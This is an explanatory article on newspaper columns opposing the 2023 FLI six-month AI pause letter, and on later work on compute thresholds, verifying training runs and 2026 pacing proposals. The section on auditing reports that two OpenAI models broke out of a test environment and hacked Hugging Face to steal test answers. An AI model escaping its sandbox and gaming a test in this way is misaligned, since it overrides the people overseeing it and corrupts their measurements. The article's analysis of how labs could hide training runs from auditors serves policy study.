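# Newspaper columnists' case against the 2023 six-month AI pause letter

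## The letter and the columns written against it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the two-page "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" in March 2023. Its signatories called on AI laboratories to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but the pause did not happen. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

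Opinion writers began answering the pause letter on the day it became news. By 6 April, Bloomberg Opinion, Reason, the Spectator, UnHerd and Fast Company had all run pieces against it. Most were columns giving a named author's opinion, but one of Bloomberg's was an editorial giving the view of its editorial board.

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs", without listing them by name, to immediately pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

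GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, which lets it answer questions or write computer code. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as a stronger successor to the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) described it as able to hold a human-like conversation, compose songs and summarise long documents. It was a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability anyone had reached.

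A laboratory makes such a model in a training run, a computation that keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. The chips work through an enormous body of text and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time, so that its predictions of the next piece of text improve. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For language models there is a common rule of thumb:

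compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Nobody can measure the power of a system that does not exist yet, but a laboratory knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) therefore suggested compute as a stand-in for power in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023. This turns the letter's demand into a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a training run falls under a rule. OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so the letter's threshold had no number. A fixed threshold also lets through stronger models each year, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount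 of compute produces, keeps rising.

Under the proposed pause, laboratories could go on selling GPT-4, connecting it to other software and doing research. FLI wrote that it was calling for a step back from the race towards larger and less predictable models, not "a pause on AI development in general". It wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust.

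The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", but the letter contains no method for one party to check that another is keeping to it. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium", though FLI did not specify which governments.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols had to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of compute, an auditing and certification system, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. It wanted watermarks to help people tell synthetic material from real, and institutions able to cope with the economic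 and political disruption it expected.

Another sentence in the letter drew more criticism than most of that list. The signatories wrote that work on powerful AI systems should go ahead "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that people can manage the risks, with more confidence required for systems with greater potential effects. The letter thus contains two requests, a pause of at least six months and a test, with no end date, for every powerful system afterwards. A reader could accept the pause and reject the test, and at least one set of critics came close to doing that.

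FLI argued that the pause had to start now because laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that their own engineers could not understand, predict or reliably control. It quoted a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of the compute they used. FLI replied, "That point is now." It listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics as evidence that societies can hold back a technology.

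### Publication and signatures

The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became news a week later. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported it for TIME at 12:01 a.m. New York time on Wednesday 29 March. Some accounts date its publication to Tuesday and others, such as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), to Wednesday, probably because the letter leaked. The Future of Life Institute admitted two days later that people had shared it on social media before the embargo ended and that pranksters had added false names to it.

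About four-fifths of the genuine signatures arrived in the first six weeks. Reuters counted more than 1,800 by Friday 31 March, and FLI's copy of 5 May lists 27,565. The total had passed 30,000 by September, when The Guardian (2023) interviewed FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark about the lack of any pause, and the Future of Life Institute page listed 33,705 in February 2026. The columnists were writing early in that rise, when the letter had roughly 1,000 to 15,000 signatures.

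### The columns

The writers who opposed the letter disagreed about whether AI was something to fear. Peter Franklin thought it was. "We absolutely should fear this technology," Franklin wrote on the evening of 29 March in UnHerd (2023), a British opinion site, adding that the signatories knew what they were talking about. But Franklin objected that China would keep developing AI while the West paused. Franklin wanted the British government to put its ablest ministers and officials in charge of AI and to recruit well beyond Westminster.

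Mark Sullivan, a senior writer at the American business magazine Fast Company, also called the letter's concerns valid in general. The analysis survives in Fast Company Middle East as *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?*, which is undated but evidently from Thursday 30 March or just after, since Sullivan mentions a tweet from that day. Sullivan argued that it was too late to contain the technology because software developers could already build GPT-4 into their own products and much of the underlying research was open to anyone. Sullivan also doubted that Congress knew enough to define a moratorium, let alone enforce one.

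Other writers thought the fear itself was the mistake. *Elon Musk is wrong to call for a pause*, published by The Spectator on 31 March 2023 and without a byline in its Australian edition, put the letter down to "Hysteria, nothing more". The writer calls ChatGPT just a tool, asks who would police a moratorium and whether anyone could trust China to respect it, and mocks a group of unelected tech leaders for warning against unelected tech leaders. The article opens with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter urging Franklin Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb, and ends with Einstein's regret. The story is an odd choice because Einstein regretted the letter when the Germans turned out not to be close to a bomb, which makes it a warning about overrating a rival as much as about predicting the future.

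Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, was milder about the signatories, calling some of them "serious people", but harder on their method. In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'*, published on 30 March, Bailey (2023) argued that they were demanding nearly perfect foresight, which humans are terrible at, and that people develop new technologies safely by trial and error. He added that China was unlikely to agree to a moratorium. In June, Reason (2023) published more examples of failed predictions, including a Smithsonian secretary's forecast that three-quarters of animal species would be extinct before 2000. These examples are good evidence that forecasters of catastrophe are often wrong, but weaker evidence about AI in particular. Bailey's own list also includes optimistic forecasts that failed, such as moon colonies in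 the 1970s and ten million driverless cars.

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column of 30 March is a slightly awkward fit among the opponents' columns. In the version that survives as Advisor Perspectives' *Elon Musk Wants to Pause AI. It's Too Late for That* (2023), Olson accuses the signatories of exaggerating what chatbots can do, but she is clearly worried about AI products already on sale. OpenAI had just begun letting businesses connect ChatGPT to their own databases and systems, with eleven companies as first test cases, and a halt to training would not affect that. She objected that the letter targeted the wrong activity, but she did not claim that nothing needed restraining.

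The economist Tyler Cowen was Bloomberg's best-known objector. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, published on 3 April, Cowen (2023) predicted that a slowdown would politicise AI development, damage American national security and drive talent out of some of the country's most innovative companies, for very little gain. Bloomberg's editorial board published its own view three days later in *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (Bloomberg Opinion, 2023). The editors treated the signatories with respect but called their programme "a formula for outright stagnation".

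Fast Company also ran an opinion article whose author warned that a "timeout" for AI could weaken the United States at a critical moment. The surviving copy is Fast Company Middle East's *POV*, and the blog post *Pausing AI is a Bad idea. I agree* (2023) credits the article to Spencer Ante. In TechRadar's *Elon Musk wants to pause AI training*, Lance Ulanoff wished good luck to anyone trying to pause AI for six minutes, never mind six months.

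Six objections recur across the seven main pieces. One is diffusion, the argument that the technology would spread anyway to more people, companies and countries. The spread of open-weight models is the hardest to stop, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters. The objection about the safety test concerns the letter's sentence on being "confident" of positive effects. In the table, "yes" means the writer argued the objection, and "briefly" means the writer raised it in a sentence or so, or through someone else's words. The entries for Cowen cover the opening of his column and a later passage that a Bloomberg colleague quoted.

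| Piece | Date (2023) | A pause could not be enforced | China would gain | The technology would spread anyway | Six months would change little | The safety test could never be met | Hidden motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin, UnHerd | 29 March | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Bailey, Reason | 30 March | briefly | yes | – | briefly | yes | – |
| Olson, Bloomberg | 30 March | – | – | yes | yes | – | – |
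| Sullivan, Fast Company Middle East | about 30 March | yes | briefly | yes | briefly | – | briefly |
| The Spectator Australia | 31 March | yes | yes | – | – | briefly | as hypocrisy |
| Cowen, Bloomberg Opinion | 3 April | – | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Bloomberg Opinion editorial | 6 April | briefly | – | – | briefly | yes | – |

Four of the seven argued outright that China would gain, making this the most common argument. The Bloomberg editors, by contrast, never mention China. They say America leads in digital technology because it held back from regulating early, and the danger they describe is one America would bring on itself.

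The columns, by contrast, hardly mention hidden motives. The Spectator's writer accuses the signatories of presumption and hysteria rather than hidden motives, and Sullivan repeats a suggestion by experts on Twitter that the rich AI companies might be the real winners. Suspicion of the signatories was much stronger outside the opinion pages. Meyer (2023) sorted the critics into groups for Fortune on 30 March, in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. The first group, which included the linguist Emily Bender, thought the letter was hype that would help companies sell AI and distrusted FLI's philosophy. The second, which included the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, objected that a pause would do nothing about harms that existing systems were already causing. Olson's column takes a position similar to the second group's. Axios' *AI's great "pause"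 debate* (2023) also reported that week that the letter was splitting AI's critics from one another as well as from its enthusiasts.

Several opponents described a broader halt than the one proposed. Bloomberg's editors wrote of "a pause in research on artificial intelligence", and Sullivan told readers that the signatories wanted companies to "stop releasing new AI models". Both descriptions are wrong, because the proposed halt covered only training runs for systems beyond GPT-4, which very few companies could then attempt. It did not cover research or the release of weaker models. The error matters when weighing their case, because the drawbacks of a halt depend on how much work it stops.

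### The pause itself and what might follow it

The Bloomberg editorial's headline predicts disaster, but its fourth paragraph begins, "The problem is not with the 'pause' per se." The editors wrote that it was "hard to see much harm" in a brief and partial moratorium if it got people to think seriously about safety. They expected a six-month pause to do little to halt AI, even if it could be enforced worldwide. They feared that it would turn into "a more generalized opposition to progress". As evidence, they cited the letter's other proposals, including new regulators, auditing and certification, and above all its sentence about confidence in positive effects.

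So the editors objected to the lasting test and the regulation around it, but nearly accepted the six-month pause. Their recommendations partly overlapped with FLI's. They wanted governments to fund research into AI risks, as the letter did, and to publish best practices. They also wanted lawmakers to ensure that companies are transparent. The main disagreement was over order, because FLI wanted proof of safety before powerful systems went ahead, while the editors wanted development to continue alongside the safety work.

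Cowen's column relies heavily on the same fear. He objected that the pause would accomplish very little and that it would damage national security. These objections are consistent because he did not expect the pause to stay short, whereas a delay too short to accomplish much should also be too short to damage national security. He wrote that even announcing a voluntary pause would attract regulators and Congress, and that nobody had said what proof would allow work to resume, so politicians might extend it indefinitely. A large part of his argument is therefore a forecast about American politics, and someone who thinks a six-month pause would end after six months has much less reason to accept it.

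Most of the opponents mentioned the harm of delay, which depends on the same forecast. The editors cited an estimate that AI might be contributing more than $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030, along with advances in medicine, climate science and education. Bailey wrote that a moratorium would delay access to "possibly quite substantial" benefits. Delaying those benefits by six months would do real harm, which could be terrible for a sick person waiting on a treatment. But the full $15 trillion measures the loss from a permanent stop, and a six-month pause would postpone some or all of that amount rather than cancel it.

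### Opinion pages that carried both sides

The Wall Street Journal's editorial board usually opposes new regulation of business, but no piece against the letter by the board, or by the paper's columnists Andy Kessler and Holman Jenkins, is available to read, so no argument against the letter can fairly be attributed to them. Kessler did write a column about AI, which National Review's *AI* quotes at length. In those extracts he argues that machines do not think. Computers win at chess and Go because those games have defined rules, he wrote, and "life doesn't have rules". Someone who accepted all of this would presumably worry less about losing control of AI, but the extracts do not mention the letter or a pause.

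In the week of the letter, the Journal published a call for a longer pause. In *A Six-Month AI Pause?*, Peggy Noonan, a columnist and former speechwriter to Ronald Reagan, agreed with the signatories on nearly everything except the length. "Pause it for a few years," she wrote, and she also suggested holding a world congress on the subject.

Her reasons had more to do with the people building AI than with the technology. She recounted a New York Times columnist's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had produced declarations of love and talk of stealing nuclear codes, and quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. But most of the column is about Meta and Google. Noonan went through the accusations against both over private data and monopoly, and recalled that Facebook had known its Instagram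 service was harming some teenage girls and had changed almost nothing. She objected that these companies were now setting the moral limits for AI. The Spectator's writer had found the letter's line about "unelected tech leaders" absurd because it came from tech leaders, but Noonan thought it was true no matter who had signed the letter.

She also agreed with Cowen that six months was too short to settle much. Cowen concluded that the pause was not worth having, while Noonan concluded that it should last for years. They disagreed because they had different expectations of how much harm would come from a long delay and how much from continuing AI development.

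On 9 April, three days after its editorial, Bloomberg Opinion published a second view, a column by the historian Niall Ferguson that BusinessWorld in the Philippines reprinted as *The aliens have landed, and we created them*. The column starts from a TIME article in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further than FLI and called for a complete worldwide halt. Ferguson took the danger seriously. He wrote that the signatories and Yudkowsky shared the belief that building superhuman AI without an international framework of rules risks catastrophe, and differed only over whether anyone could devise such a framework in six months. He thought Yudkowsky's doubts about that were "almost certainly right".

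Ferguson compared the proposed pause with past efforts to control nuclear and biological weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put nuclear research under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and an arms race followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, but the Soviets continued their programme. If AI is as dangerous as these weapons, he reasoned, a six-month pause will probably achieve little, and a complete freeze has about as much chance as the Baruch Plan had. This history supports the letter somewhat more than his conclusion suggests. The nuclear controls were slow and partial, but by Ferguson's own account they kept the number of nuclear powers down and helped shrink the superpowers' arsenals.

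He also criticized the letter's opponents. He complained that the defenders of AI "all seem to be quite heavily invested" in it, and that most of them conceded at least some risk in building systems more intelligent than people. He included his friend Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn. By his summary, Hoffman was asking for trust because restraint would leave the work to worse people.

Ferguson did share the sceptics' doubt that anyone could make the industry stop, writing, "Good luck turning all that off." Private companies were building AI, whereas governments had built the bomb. Citing Stanford University's annual survey of the field, he put private investment in AI at $92 billion worldwide in 2022, more than half of it in the United States. Companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models that year, he noted, compared with three from universities.

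## The objection that a pause could not be enforced

The headline on Bailey's column in Reason ended "It's a Bad Idea and Won't Work Anyway." Sullivan, the Spectator's writer and Bloomberg's editors also doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. None of them spent long on the objection, which covers at least three problems. First, nobody could order every laboratory in the world to stop. Second, a laboratory might carry on in secret. Third, nobody can tell laboratories what they have to stop doing without a way to measure which systems are "more powerful than GPT-4".

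Columnists who raised this objection focused mostly on who would have the authority to enforce a pause. Bailey assumed that American and European governments would impose a moratorium, and thought it "unlikely" that China would agree to one. The Spectator's writer asked who would police it, and Niall Ferguson doubted that anyone could make the industry stop.

The columnists wrote much less about detection. The Spectator's writer asked whether anyone could trust China to respect a moratorium, which matters only if cheating is hard to detect, but did not argue that it is. The clearest statement of the problem is in a news report. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* correctly noted that the letter "does not suggest how a halt on development could be verified". It also included a good example of the difficulty. It quoted a version of the letter that asked laboratories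 to stop training systems "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5", words that are missing from the final text. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company was not training GPT-5, which was probably true, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

Sullivan came closest to raising the problem of measurement when he doubted that Congress knew enough to define a moratorium. The bluntest version of the objection appears in the 31 March FAQ from the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. An imaginary questioner there objects that "we don't even know what 'more powerful than GPT-4' means".

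### Measuring "more powerful than GPT-4"

The Future of Life Institute answered a question in its FAQ by pointing to the compute threshold, writing that most researchers agreed compute was currently a good proxy for a system's power. It added that the demand affected only "a very small pool of actors". The FAQ also reworded the demand, replacing systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 with models "larger than GPT-4".

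FLI still gave no number. Its nearest approach to one is in a policy paper that it published on 12 April, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). A chart there reproduces an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took about 700% more compute than the next closest model, Google's Minerva, and about 7,000% more than GPT-3. OpenAI had published GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb turns the comparison into a figure:

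GPT-3: 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-4: 71 × (3.2 × 10²³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

(7,000% more is 71 times as much.) People usually round this to 2 × 10²⁵. It is an outsider's estimate.

Governments soon wrote thresholds of this kind into law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two more thresholds. The European Union's AI Act puts extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The American AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025, used 10²⁶. GPT-4's training compute was twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. So Sullivan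 was too pessimistic about definitions, at least if a rough one will do.

These rules require reports, tests or licences above a threshold, but none requires anyone to stop training, so a badly placed threshold does limited damage. It would do more damage under a ban. A laboratory just below the threshold could continue with a model nearly as capable as an illegal one, and every laboratory would have a reason to stay just below it.

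Fixed compute thresholds also go out of date. By FLI's figures, only GPT-4 had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the time of the letter. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would have done so by the end of 2028. A regulator could raise the threshold every year, but each time it would have to decide whether the models it was releasing from oversight had become safe or had only become more common.

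The more serious problem is that capable models can stay below the compute threshold. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier. A rule like the 2023 American order would have missed them, as more efficient algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability needs. Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. That should lower confidence in outside estimates generally, including the one for GPT-4, and means a regulator would depend on the companies' own figures.

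This is a stronger objection to the letter's lasting test than to its six-month pause. FLI had written that compute was "currently" a good proxy, and the relation between compute and capability would have shifted only somewhat in six months. By the end of 2026, it had been shifting for more than three and a half years.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different yardstick in November 2026. Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often convert this into perplexity:

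perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, so its average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to pass each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does, so such limits follow capability more closely than a count of operations.

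Kaplan pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn things like solving science problems and writing code. A laboratory could keep to a limit on pretraining loss and still improve its model through reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, called the idea good but weaker than other proposals, partly because developers could game it. One of their examples is a model that never uses the letter "Z", which would score a worse perplexity because it would predict ordinary text badly, but would still be extremely capable.

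Loss is a better measure of a model's power than compute, but it is harder to check from outside. An inspector can estimate compute from the chips in a building and how long they have been running, but needs access to the model itself to check its loss.

### Finding a secret training run

The length of a training run follows from its compute and the hardware:

time = compute ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

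For a run of GPT-4's estimated size on 25,000 chips, each delivering 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, this gives:

(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (25,000 × 1.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7.3 million seconds ≈ 84 days

The speed is roughly a third of the maximum that Nvidia quotes for its A100, the standard AI chip of the time. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a third is realistic.

Hiding 25,000 of these chips would have been difficult in 2023. At about $10,000 each, they would have cost about $250 million. With their servers, they would have drawn about 20 megawatts, enough for some 17,000 American homes, so the electricity company would have known about them. So would Nvidia, which sold them, as well as the builders and the staff.

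Using fewer chips makes the site smaller but the run longer. With a tenth of the chips, the run would take 840 days. Finishing a run of this size within a six-month pause would take about 11,500 chips, which would still require a large data centre. This favours the letter more than its defenders seem to have noticed, because it makes a short pause easier to police than a long one. Someone cheating on a ban of several years could use a small site and wait.

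FLI built its plan for enforcement on these facts. In *Policymaking in the Pause*, the Future of Life Institute argued that governments can monitor compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because it is fairly easy to measure and because few companies make advanced chips. It proposed that:

- developers complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised compute
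- governments monitor the use of compute at data centres in their own territory
- chip firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs
- large suppliers of chips and cloud computing check who their customers are

The firmware idea was the most ambitious. FLI cited a design by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University. In outline, the chips would log occasional snapshots of the model they were training, the developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would recompute parts of it to check whether the records matched the snapshots. Inspectors could then learn what a chip had been doing, which they could not learn from an electricity bill.

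The plan is a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody could ever detect a breach, but it could not help a pause that was supposed to begin at once. Governments had none of these systems in April 2023, and FLI itself noted that Chinese companies had got around existing American export rules by renting compute from cloud providers. A pause that spring would have had to rely on company statements, leaks by employees and whatever chip sellers were willing to disclose. That might have been enough for six months, because GPT-4 was so far ahead of the next model and only a handful of companies were able to match it, but it is hard to be confident because nobody tried.

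Inspectors also cannot tell from the size of a data centre alone what its chips are being used for. The same 25,000 chips can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one or answer customers' questions, so a developer could hide a forbidden run at a site inspectors already know about.

That problem has grown as data centers have grown. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Musk's Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each H100 also runs at about a third of its maximum, Colossus 1 could have done GPT-4's training run in under a week. The trend implies four more doublings by December 2026, which would cut that to about ten hours. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google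 and Meta at probably less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Monitoring FLI's "very small pool" of developers would therefore no longer cover most of the machines that could do the work. A run at the 2026 frontier is larger than GPT-4's and so harder to hide among other jobs, though Kaplan's figures suggest that the difference is smaller than outsiders had thought.

backslashN, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, drew the gloomy conclusion the day after Kaplan's article. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the writer called the figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on checking compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model needs less compute than its designers thought, there are more clusters to watch.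 Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov noted that Kaplan had said "most" models, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest ones had used more than 10²⁶ operations. A third thought that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. That seems about right. Cheaper training shortens the time for which compute checks can hold, without making them useless.

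Recent research has moved from looking for hidden buildings to auditing known ones. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every AI company keep a database of all the compute it uses. Each entry would record a job's chip-hours and details such as the chip type, user, model and data. The company would weight the different chips to make them comparable, sort jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publish the totals. In their example, a company that is not holding back spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research. Under an agreed slowdown, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

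They argue that the basic version, which relies on the logs alone, is not robust enough for a real slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A company could, for instance, label a training job as customer service. They think further measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6%, even against a determined cheat.

If the 6% error means 6% of a company's compute, an auditor could still easily tell a company spending 20% on capabilities from one spending 66%, so a general slowdown looks enforceable. A ban on particular training runs does not, because a company with a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them within that error. At a third of their maximum speed, those chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 55 days. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that.

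Auditors also need the company to let them in, and the first attempts show that this can be awkward. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how it divides its compute, and announced plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access like that of its own risk teams. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This concern is fair but also a real obstacle, because those developers would need convincing that Anthropic was keeping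 to a limit, and they would have to take METR's word for it.

Even a company may not know everything its own machines are doing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A months-long training run is far harder for a company to overlook than one test, but an outside auditor relying on company logs can learn only what the company recorded.

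### Who could order a stop

The signatories asked laboratories to pause and called on governments to step in only if the laboratories failed to act. A voluntary pause needs no authority to enforce it, and the Future of Life Institute cited a precedent in its FAQ. In the 1970s, biologists worried about recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, and halted their own experiments. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, scientists and government experts agreed to prohibit some experiments and wrote rules for the others, after which the field flourished.

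The biologists' halt is a good precedent for a short pause that experts accept willingly, but a weaker one for AI. The biologists were mostly academics who depended on public grants, so their funders could enforce the rules. The AI laboratories were companies in a commercial race, and Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in one of them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) guessed in the same FAQ that the laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure to keep going, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. By 30 May, FLI conceded in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

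Only governments were left to enforce a pause. In April, the Future of Life Institute had asked for national AI agencies with the power to set a threshold, demand impact assessments and act on the risks they found, eventually coordinated by an international body. Its *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023), published in May, went further, proposing audits of a developer's safety plans before any large training run and organisations modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. These proposals describe the authority that the columnists found missing, but as of December 2026 no body has power over training runs worldwide.

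The columnists underestimated what a government can do within its own country. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration, which disliked AI regulation, held back models from two leading American companies. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that its capabilities resembled those that had led to the Anthropic restrictions. These restrictions applied to release, whereas the letter concerned training, but a government that can make a company withdraw a finished product could presumably also forbid it to start training a new one. Washington's lack of will was a bigger obstacle to a pause in 2023 than any lack of means.

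Laws written in advance have worked less well. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier model safety, did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Before signing it, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, whose sponsor, Scott Wiener, called the veto a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 too, but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lawmakers behind three state laws, called on the laboratories to negotiate a common framework for pacing that outsiders could verify. State legislators can regulate companies that do business in their states, but they cannot conclude a treaty.

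### The laboratories ask for a way to slow down

Three years after the columns, some of the companies the letter had addressed began asking for the means of enforcing a pause that it had lacked. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. They thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and expected Anthropic to use it if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

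The essay also makes one of the best cases that a pause would be hard to enforce. Anthropic wrote that several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to check on the others. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," Favaro and Clark wrote, and the inputs have many legitimate uses. They noted that countries have verified arms agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but that the necessary systems and trust took decades to build. They added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The 2023 letter did fairly well on the trigger, since it called for an immediate pause. It gave only a minimum period and a vague safety standard for lifting the pause, and it named no adjudicator.

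The essay's authors were worried about the incentive to cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the standard name for the problem: everyone may be safer if all the laboratories slow down, but any one that slows alone risks defeat. A little algebra shows what checks can do about it. Suppose a laboratory would gain G from a secret training run, would lose L if the others caught it, and has a probability p of being caught. Cheating pays when:

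(1 − p) × G > p × L

If a developer would lose as much by being caught as it would gain from an undetected secret run, cheating is a bad bet once checks catch slightly more than half of all secret runs. Verification therefore does not have to be perfect, though some of the columnists seem to have assumed that it does. But if nobody has the authority to punish a cheat, being caught costs the developer nothing, and cheating is worthwhile however good the monitoring is, unless detection is certain.

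On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company. Other signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

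In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the employees' letter in full, with a rough count of signatures by company. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its laboratory DeepMind. The signers were a small minority at each company but included a much larger share of the senior researchers.

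The signatories want Washington to support international work on the technical means and rules that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

The statement's signatories concede much of the 2023 columnists' point about enforcement. They write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. If that was true in July 2026, it was also true in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a "verifiable" pause to start immediately. But the signatories treat the lack of tools as a reason to build them rather than to drop the idea, as the columnists did.

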